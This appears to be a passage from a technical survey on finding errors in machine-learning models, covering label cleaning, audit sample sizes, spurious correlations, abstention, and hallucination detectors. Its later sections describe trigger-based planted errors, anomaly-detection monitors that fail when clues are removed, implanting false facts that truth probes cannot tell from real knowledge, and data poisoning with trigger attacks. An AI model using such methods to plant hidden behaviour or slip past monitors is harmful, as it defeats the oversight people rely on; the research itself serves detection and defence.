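Cleaning training labels improved accuracy too. Bernhardt and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 5,000 pictures with 30% of the labels wrong. Its accuracy rose from 64.1% to 70.9% after they used a pretrained network to choose about a third of the pictures and relabelled those. With all labels correct, it was 73.6%.

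They also tried selecting the pictures on which slightly different versions of the network disagreed most, a common method in active learning. Retraining after this selection gave nearly the same accuracy as their own ranking (68.3% against 68.4%, when an ordinary network made the selection), but the method corrected far fewer labels. Disagreement tends to be highest near the boundary between classes, and a clearly mislabelled picture can be far from that boundary.

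Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a network can learn consistent errors, which then go undetected. In the 5% group, the wrong records match the network's predictions and so get low priority for review, while the few correct records go to the top of the list. An annotator would confirm those labels and move on. This would not show whether the rest of the group is wrong, because the confirmed labels would be correct even if all the records were accurate.

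### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong as well as which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a version that needs no trusted labels and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts (four in their experiments). Predict each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no example's own label influences its prediction.
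2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples by recorded label and assigned class, and scale the counts up to the full dataset.
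5. Remove the examples whose assigned class differs from their recorded label, and train on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. A picture labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.75 for "cat" counts as a mislabelled cat, but a picture labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.75 for "dog" does not count as a mislabelled dog, because 0.75 is below the threshold for dogs. If 1,000 pictures are labelled "dog", and 540 of them reach the threshold for dogs and 60 reach the threshold for cats, the method estimates that 10% of the 1,000 are cats, because 60 is 10% of the 600 that reach a threshold.

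Separate thresholds make the method less sensitive to poor calibration, because if a classifier overstates its confidence in dogs, the threshold for dogs rises too. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method finds all the wrong labels and no others, even when the probabilities contain some error. Most importantly, the chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class. They used the method to clean training data and outperformed seven other approaches on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise of this kind.

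When this condition fails, the method can remove correctly labelled examples and keep mislabelled ones. Suppose that 98% of the records in the 5% group have the wrong label, 0. A classifier trained on three parts of the data would learn this error and apply it to the fourth, giving label 0 a probability of 0.98. The method would accept the mislabelled records. It would flag the other 2%, which are labelled correctly, because 0.98 is above the threshold for class 0 (about 0.91). Removing them would leave only mislabelled records in the group.

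### Training with a trusted set

Trusted labels make some otherwise hopeless cases easy. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method described earlier, which estimates the noise matrix by running a classifier on trusted examples. They trained networks at eleven levels of label corruption, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. In the table, 5% of the training images have trusted labels, and each figure is roughly the test error averaged over these levels. "Flips" means that all the wrong labels in a class are the same.

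| Dataset and corruption | Trusted images only | All images, no correction | Matrix from most confident images | Matrix from trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, uniform** | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| **CIFAR-10, flips** | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| **CIFAR-100, uniform** | 82.4% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| **CIFAR-100, flips** | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |

With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, using the trusted images was barely better than using a matrix estimated from the images the classifier was most confident about. With flips, the trusted images reduced the error from 38.6% to 6.6%. Once more than half of a class's labels have flipped, the noisy data give the wrong answer for that class, and only outside information can reveal this. But consistent flips preserve a lot of information. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat", a few trusted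 images are enough to correct all the labels.

Five per cent of the CIFAR training images is 2,500, or 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. More trusted images helped most with uniform noise on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 42.4% to 33.9% with 5,000 and to 27.3% with 12,500. With flips, the error fell only from 27.1% to 24.7% over the same range.

These experiments corrupted labels class by class, a pattern that a single noise matrix can describe. If an error pocket (a recognisable group of inputs that the predictor gets wrong) held 1% of inputs, about 25 of 2,500 trusted images would come from it. Averaging those 25 with the rest into a matrix would hide the pocket, but someone who examined the network's mistakes on the trusted images might notice what they had in common.

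### How many labels to audit

An audit with trusted labels can reveal a pocket without any assumption about the noise. If the pocket holds a share p of inputs, n random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one case, this has to be at most 0.05, so:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.07, so the audit needs 299 draws.

| Pocket's share of inputs | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one case | Draws for a 99% chance |
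|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 59 | 90 |
| **1%** | 299 | 459 |
| **0.5%** | 598 | 919 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The values in the 95% column are close to 3 divided by the pocket's share. Dataset size hardly matters as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample, so 299 draws work as well for a million inputs as for 50,000.

An auditor who draws one case from a pocket of errors may not recognise the pocket. If the pocket holds 1% of inputs and the predictor is also wrong on 8% of the others, 299 draws will contain about three errors from the pocket and 24 scattered errors. The auditor has to notice that those three have something in common. For a 95% chance of drawing at least three cases from the pocket, the auditor needs 628 draws.

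### Where to look

Targeted sampling saves effort if the auditor has a good idea of where the errors are. Suppose the pocket contains 1% of all inputs and lies entirely within a category that contains 10% of them, such as patients with chronic lung disease. One in ten patients in that category then belongs to the pocket, so a random sample of 29 of the category's patients has a 95% chance of including at least one from the pocket. As with the asthma rule, the auditor has to learn where to look from something other than the records.

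Dividing the audit evenly among categories saves very little. With 20 equal categories and the whole pocket in one of them, the auditor needs 14 draws from each category to have the same chance of finding it, or 280 in total instead of 299. The errors would at least appear together in one category.

Low-confidence sampling works when the predictor is less confident in the pocket than elsewhere. If its confidence is 0.90 in the pocket and 0.95 elsewhere, an auditor who starts with the least confident predictions reaches the pocket immediately. If its confidence in the pocket is 0.98 instead, the auditor reaches the pocket last. With 10,000 inputs, 100 of them in the pocket, the auditor would then check 9,900 others first, whereas 299 random draws would probably include at least one input from the pocket.

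Active label cleaning and confident learning select labels that contradict the predictor, and they fail in a similar way in the 5% group. Bernhardt and colleagues note that random selection can be better when a dataset has more wrong labels than right ones. Wrong labels can also outnumber right ones inside a pocket even when most labels in the dataset are correct. An auditor who can check 1,000 labels could therefore draw the first 299 at random and choose the other 701 with active label cleaning, which corrects scattered errors more efficiently.

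## Experiments with misleading correlations and under-represented groups

A model can learn to make confident errors even when every training label is correct. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on land or water backgrounds, and the task is to classify the bird. Most of the waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Models trained on the data often classify waterbirds on land as landbirds, even though those 56 pictures are labeled correctly.

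### How a background becomes evidence

Suppose half of all pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A land background is then 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. If shape and background are otherwise unrelated, a model that minimises log loss multiplies the odds from the background by the odds from the bird's shape. The table shows its predictions for waterbirds.

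| Odds of "waterbird" from the bird's shape | Answer on water | Answer on land |
|---|---|---|
| **2 to 1** | Waterbird, 97% | Landbird, 90% (wrong) |
| **9 to 1** | Waterbird, 99% | Landbird, 68% (wrong) |
| **40 to 1** | Waterbird, 99.9% | Waterbird, 68% |

The model correctly labels a waterbird on a land background only if the bird's shape favours "waterbird" by more than 19 to 1, and even then its confidence may be modest. It can be much more confident when it mislabels a waterbird with an indistinct shape. This confidence is calibrated for the data as a whole, because 90% of the pictures with a land background and a shape that favours "waterbird" by 2 to 1 show landbirds.

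Waterbirds on land are familiar inputs, like the asthmatics. Their recorded labels are correct, unlike those of the mislabelled 5% group in the earlier example, so anyone who measures accuracy on them separately will see the errors.

### Abstention and the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether letting a model abstain protects under-represented groups. They divided each of five datasets into groups, one for every combination of label and misleading feature. They trained models in the standard way, to minimise average loss, without information about the groups. A model answered only if its softmax confidence reached a threshold, which was the same for all groups.

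| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Worst group's accuracy as abstention increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | Blond hair in photographs of faces | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| **Waterbirds** | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| **CheXpert-device** | Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
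| **CivilComments** | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
| **MultiNLI** | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Unrelated pairs with negation | Rises slowly |

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, the more confident the model was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, answering only half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Using Monte Carlo dropout for the confidence score gave similar results.

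The X-ray example resembles the asthma case. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with chest tubes, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. It then fails on patients who have the disease but no tube, and these patients may still need a diagnosis.

Abstention can lower accuracy in one group while raising it overall. Suppose that a model is right on 40 of the 100 members of a group, and a threshold rejects 50 of its answers, 30 of which are right. That leaves 10 right and 40 wrong, so accuracy in the group falls from 40% to 20%. Suppose that the other 900 inputs have 855 right answers before abstention, and 445 right and 5 wrong afterwards. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 91%, so an operator who checks only the average will think that abstention is working.

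Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the model but ignores groups when choosing them. In the example, the reference would keep 51% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones in every group, giving 44% accuracy in the small group. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

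### The margin distribution

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues studied the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the softmax probability of the predicted class. A probability of 0.5 therefore gives a confidence of zero. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on inputs with margins between −τ and τ, so:

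accuracy = share above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the distribution, so accuracy depends on the relative sizes of the two remaining tails. The table shows this for normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Accuracy if the curve is centred at −0.25 | Accuracy if it is centred at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (no abstention)** | 40% | 60% |
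| **1** | 32% | 68% |
| **2** | 23% | 77% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, accuracy never falls as the abstention threshold rises if it is at least 50% without abstention, and never rises if it starts below 50%. This fits CelebA, where accuracy in the worst group starts below 50%. The theorem does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where accuracy in the worst group starts above 50% but the margins have a long tail of confident errors. On these two datasets, accuracy first rose and then fell as the threshold increased.

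Even a group that starts with accuracy above 50% can fall further behind the others when a model abstains. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of the worst group and 5% of the other inputs. For the worst group to do at least as well as under the reference, the model must at first reject at least eight times as large a share of that group as of the others. A model that met this condition would reduce the group's errors partly by answering fewer of its inputs.

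### Uneven answer rates

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured how unevenly abstention affects groups in three pretrained models. These models classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, and had no specific training on Waterbirds. The researchers used the gap between the two highest raw outputs as the confidence score and set thresholds so that the models answered about 80% of pictures. The group with the lowest answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

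The likely reason is that the score is high when bird and background agree. Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds and found that switching between land and water changed the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Using the highest raw output alone reduced the difference in answer rates to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the same change raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so a score that treats groups more evenly on one dataset can do more harm on another.

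These results also fit the 50% dividing line. When the text descriptions used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", all three models were wrong on more than half of the pictures they answered in the worst group. When the models answered fewer pictures, their error rate rose in that group but fell overall.

| Model | Worst-group error, answering about 90% | Worst-group error, answering about 70% | Overall error, answering about 90% | Overall error, answering about 70% |
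|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI CLIP** | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| **LAION CLIP** | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| **SigLIP** | 51.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

When the descriptions named 200 bird species instead, worst-group error was at most 31% at the higher answer rate, and abstention lowered it.

### Surnames and birthplaces

Language models can learn similar correlations between facts about people. A surname is evidence of where someone was born, so a model can confidently give a birthplace for a person who never appeared in its training data.

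Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied misleading correlations using profiles of 20,000 fictional people. Each profile had six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. A coefficient ρ set the strength of the correlation between surname and attribute. With probability ρ, a person got the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise they got one drawn at random from all the possible values. At ρ = 0, surnames carried no information about the attributes, and at ρ = 0.9, the value assigned to a surname was right at least 90% of the time. They trained small language models on 10,000 of the profiles, each written in 50 different ways, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of the same people.

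One experiment tested hallucination detectors by asking a model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from its training data and of new people created by changing middle names. Every answer about a new person counted as a hallucination. Some detectors measured how uncertain the model was about its next word, and another used its attention patterns. Others were linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal activations.

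The AUROC for separating answers about known people from answers about new ones fell sharply as ρ rose, and most detectors performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers further trained SmolLM2, a released model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the profiles.

This test is closer to novelty detection than to error detection, because the new people have no true birthplace. If they were real and followed the same pattern, a guess based on surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, and high confidence would be justified. So the experiment mainly shows that the detectors stop distinguishing remembered facts from good guesses. The guess would be wrong for the roughly one person in ten whose surname is misleading, and the detectors would give little warning.

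Wang and colleagues added training examples in which the correct response to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know", but this did not solve the problem. When the correlation was stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusing to answer about known people, so refusals became a poorer guide to whether the training data contained the person. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million, but even a billion is very small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about scaling in general.

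### Why confidence cannot separate memory from guessing

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified mathematical model. Each person is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In the correlation regions, 99% of points have the region's majority label. In the noisy region, each label is a coin flip, so the predictor can only memorise it. The predictor outputs a number f(x), and a detector flags the answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold.

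Their predictor is kernel regression, which bases its output on nearby training points and approximates very wide neural networks. Its behaviour depends on how closely it fits the data:

- **Smooth fit:** A penalty on complexity makes the predictor learn the average label. Its output approaches 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in size in the correlation regions and zero in the noisy region. It forgets individual facts in the noisy region and is confident about every new person in the correlation regions.
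- **Pure memorisation:** If each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, the output is zero for almost every new person. Detection is then easy, but the predictor has learned no general pattern.
- **Benign overfitting:** The predictor fits every training label exactly but stays close to the average label elsewhere. It remembers the facts in the noisy region, but its output for new people in the correlation regions is still about 0.98, so any lower threshold accepts them.

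A predictor that learns the correlation is therefore confident about new people who fit it, even if it has also memorised every training example. In this model, 99% of these confident answers would be right. The theorem covers only detectors that use the size of the output, so the evidence against internal probes comes only from the experiments.

### Tests on released models

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not control the correlations in these models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a proxy. For the names in each question and in the model's most common answer over ten attempts, they calculated:

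co-occurrence = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

When co-occurrence was higher, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. On the two open models, every detector got worse at separating right from wrong answers as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than guessing on the fifth of questions with the highest co-occurrence.

When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had a co-occurrence of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

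These results are consistent with the controlled experiments but do not establish the cause. Questions whose names often appear together may also be easier, which would justify some of the extra confidence. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain why the detectors got worse, but questions with high and low co-occurrence may differ in other ways.

### Training for the worst group

The margin analysis suggests correcting differences between groups before using abstention. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average loss of any group. Accuracy became much more similar across groups. Abstention then consistently raised accuracy in the worst group, at about the same rate as under the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

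On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups still dropped when the models answered only about 20% of inputs. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-confidence examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled. When a model answers very few inputs, a few mislabeled test examples can therefore look like confident errors.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for new inputs. This is a common limitation. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) needed group labels.

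### Finding groups without labels

*HiBug2* (2025) describes two ways to look for groups with unusually many errors, called error slices. One is to cluster similar errors and have a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. The other is to tag every picture with attributes, such as "on grass" or "at night", and search for combinations of tags with high error rates.

*UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities to produce text descriptions of misleading features. Retraining with group DRO on the groups it found gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, where it matched group DRO with the true groups.

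Other methods rely on more outside information. *CB-SLICE* (2026) outperformed its competitors at recovering known error groups, but on Waterbirds it used 112 annotations of bird parts as well as the background itself. Its validation data also lacked the misleading correlation, so they contained more informative cases than a sample of the training data would. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked an annotator whether selected errors belonged to the same group. On several groups of toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group labels.

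The benchmarks also have problems. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used a public collection of 886 test settings with predefined error groups and found that the models did better than average on several of those groups. A method that correctly ignored such a group would score lower as a result.

More fundamentally, these methods count errors against the recorded labels, so they would miss the mislabelled 5% group and the asthma rule, because in both cases the predictions agree with the records.

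### Rare examples and wrong labels look alike

Another approach treats examples that are hard to learn as members of under-represented groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. GEORGE clusters each class by the network's internal features and applies group DRO to the clusters.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested both methods on training data in which 1% or 2% of the examples were poisoned. The methods selected 93% to 97% of the rarest genuine group for extra weight, but also 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples. In one attack on CelebA, the poison taught the model to misclassify pictures that contained a trigger pattern. With JTT, the attack succeeded on 97.7% of test pictures, but on only 0.3% when the researchers removed the poisoned examples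 from JTT's selection by hand.

Loss alone may not be enough to separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled examples of a rare group. Suppose a model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.98 for a typical landbird on land, and "waterbird" a probability of 0.10 for a typical waterbird on land. The correctly labelled waterbird has a loss of 2.3, while a landbird on land with the wrong label "waterbird" has a loss of 3.9. If we select examples with losses above a threshold, any threshold low enough to include the waterbird also includes the mislabelled landbird. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved a version of this for labels flipped in the group that is easiest for the model, assuming the model's probabilities vary little within each group.

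Defences against poisoning can mistakenly remove rare examples as outliers. With one such defence, worst-group accuracy on a sample of CelebA was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented the defence from removing any rare examples.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabelled examples can be distinguished from under-represented ones during training, because the loss on mislabelled examples is erratic while the loss on under-represented ones is consistently high. Its method, which gives extra weight to high-loss examples, still beat the alternatives when 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random. This is reasonable evidence for the argument when label errors are random, but wrong labels that follow a pattern could also produce a consistently high loss, at least until the model learns the pattern.

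One way to avoid the problem is to use a small trusted set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used clean examples with group labels to decide how much weight to give the rest of the data. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the rest of the data were randomly corrupted. Most correctly labelled examples from rare groups got more weight than examples from common groups, and nearly all the mislabelled examples got a weight close to zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small set.

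## Experiments with deliberately planted errors

Researchers who plant an error in a model know which answers are wrong and how the error got there, which they rarely know about accidental errors. Some planted errors appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a particular name. These may leave an unusual trace inside the model, because it still has to answer the same kind of question correctly when the trigger is absent. Other planted errors are false facts spread through the training text, and these may leave no such trace once they have become part of the model's ordinary knowledge.

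### Errors triggered by a name

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". They used twelve sets of questions, each question having two possible answers. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. In the set on capitals, he assumes that each region's largest city is its capital, which is often right. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each set.

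They then trained linear probes on each layer's activations to score whether a statement is true, using only Alice questions. On these, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. On Bob questions, where the two can differ, most probes in the middle layers still indicated the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's answer instead.

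The AUROC here is for separating true statements from false ones. To put it on a common scale, Mallen and colleagues calculated:

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice questions, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers and tested on Bob questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob questions. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

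This is good evidence that a probe can find errors on familiar inputs, since the models had seen many Bob questions in training. But the same training also taught the models to answer such questions correctly for Alice. On the hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's, so learning Bob's mistakes removed almost none of the information about the right answer. The mislabelled 5% group in the earlier example has no equivalent of Alice's correct answers, because nearly all of its records support the wrong answer.

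### Detecting an unusual way of answering

A monitor might instead look for signs that a model is working in an unusual way, without trying to recover the right answer. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The version that Mallen and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Run the model on easy Alice questions and record the output of a probe at every layer.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to these sets of outputs.
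3. For a new question, measure how far its outputs lie from the centre of the distribution, using the Mahalanobis distance, and flag the question if the distance is large.

The best probes separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was at or near 1 on most of the arithmetic tasks and between 0.72 and 0.83 on a set of science questions, where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

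The names may have helped the detector. Every reference question mentioned Alice, so a question with any other name would look unusual even if the model answered it normally. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this clue by using 16 names for each way of answering. The reference questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve other names of each type, so every test name was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, detection improved on only one task and got much worse on many.

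Johnston and colleagues then tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on two models, and no detector worked across both models and all tasks. The quantum entropy scoring rule averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, average scores on every task other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Running several detectors together would probably not help much, because the tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the others.

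These AUROC figures measure how well a detector separates Bob questions from Alice questions, not wrong answers from right ones. Bob's rules often give the right answer. On questions where Bob and Alice agree, quantum entropy still separated Bob questions from Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. On Llama, it did slightly better where they agree. The detector was therefore picking up which rule the model was using. If Bob's rule is right on 70 of 100 questions, a detector that flags all 100 catches 30 errors and rejects 70 right answers. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know that the rule exists, but it is a wasteful way to screen individual answers.

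### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied errors with no trigger. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how closely each resembled what the model had learned in its original training. The facts fell into four categories by how much they conflicted with that training.

| Category | Example of a false fact | Conflict with earlier training |
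|---|---|---|
| **After the training data end** | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| **Before the training data end** | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Some text on the event, but no basic knowledge |
| **Subtle** | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| **Egregious** | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

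The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true. They called the resulting pattern of behaviour and activations a "belief" and measured it in three ways.

**Generalisation.** Some questions tested whether the model would use a false fact that the question didn't mention. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both produced answers that fitted the false facts, although egregious facts had less effect on practical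 tasks. Weight editing did poorly. One model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

**Resistance to challenge.** Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The model often gave up false facts that had been stated in the prompt. Except for some of the egregious ones, it kept most of the facts it had learned from documents, and it often defended them with details from those invented documents.

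Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference. The researchers tested six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) and asked it to look for contradictions. It rarely changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. Both models are well behind the state of the art, and Slocum and colleagues say it is unclear how more capable systems would behave. Still, a model's confirmation of its own answer is weak evidence if the answer and the check rely on the same false fact.

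**Internal probes.** The researchers trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts outside the egregious category met this test, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. Models often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so a "true" reading from this probe is a poor guide to how firmly a model will hold to a statement, and an even poorer guide to whether the statement is correct.

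### Which facts passed as true

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also covered 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted true facts makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

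The probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. But among those implanted with documents, it classified as true every falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it identified more of the falsehoods about earlier events but still classified all the later ones as true.

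A linear probe trained on the other 59 topics could not distinguish the facts that passed from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues describe these facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is a broader claim than the test supports. A probe trained on the topic itself might find a difference, but whoever trained it would already need to know the truth about that topic.

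The later events were also the easiest case. For the true versions, the researchers had chosen newsworthy events that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The false versions, in which these events didn't happen, therefore often seemed plausible to the model before any training, so training had little existing knowledge to overturn.

Egregiously false facts conflict with much of what a model already knows, and training on documents about one such fact does not remove all of that knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe can use this kind of conflict to detect a false fact, but there is much less conflict when the fact has few connections to anything else the model has learned.

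The probe may also have relied partly on the style of the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. They also found that the probe used features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text was, as well as features related to truth. Recognising odd documents would not help detect ordinary corruption. The records of asthmatics surviving pneumonia, for example, would have looked like any other hospital records.

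### Facts supplied in the prompt

An ordinary model will often go along with a false fact in its prompt, but its answer usually attributes the fact to the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document. They then tested it on facts that had not appeared in training.

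A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about new facts from the same generator as the training facts, the share of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On false facts from two public datasets, the share was lower but still rose with the number of training facts.

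For comparison, the researchers trained 25 separate models, each on documents about one false fact. The single model nearly matched these models for three of the four categories on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates. It was weaker on questions that assumed the true version and in conversations where the user twice told it to reconsider. It also did worse on events after the end of the training data. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts about such events with documents, they were the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge, but here the model tended to attribute them to the prompt because it had no other information about them.

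Adding reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt made the single model match the separate ones on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may simply have taught the model not to mention the prompt. Their belief rate is based on the same behaviour, so it can no longer show whether anything else changed.

They therefore also examined the activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. A false fact in the prompt produced many such words in the original model, but in the newly trained model it produced about as few as a true fact did.

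The results for the separate models are more relevant to corrupted training data. The lens showed signs of falsity for false facts that a model had not been trained on, but not for the false fact that the model had learned from documents. A monitor based on this lens would therefore miss the one error that training had introduced, while still appearing to work on other falsehoods. The comparison is imperfect because the text for the unlearned facts came from a different model, and because the absence of a few words is only indirect evidence about what a model represents as true. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

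Document training did have one visible side effect. The separate models became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral or river, while the single model kept most of this ability. An auditor could test for such damage without knowing which fact was false, but the result would not show which answers to distrust. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the damage, because neither kind of training clearly changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

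### Poisoned medical text

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a medical study by Alber and colleagues in which benchmarks also failed to reveal poisoning. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Adversarial prompts are meant to bring out bad answers, so the increase in everyday use could be smaller.

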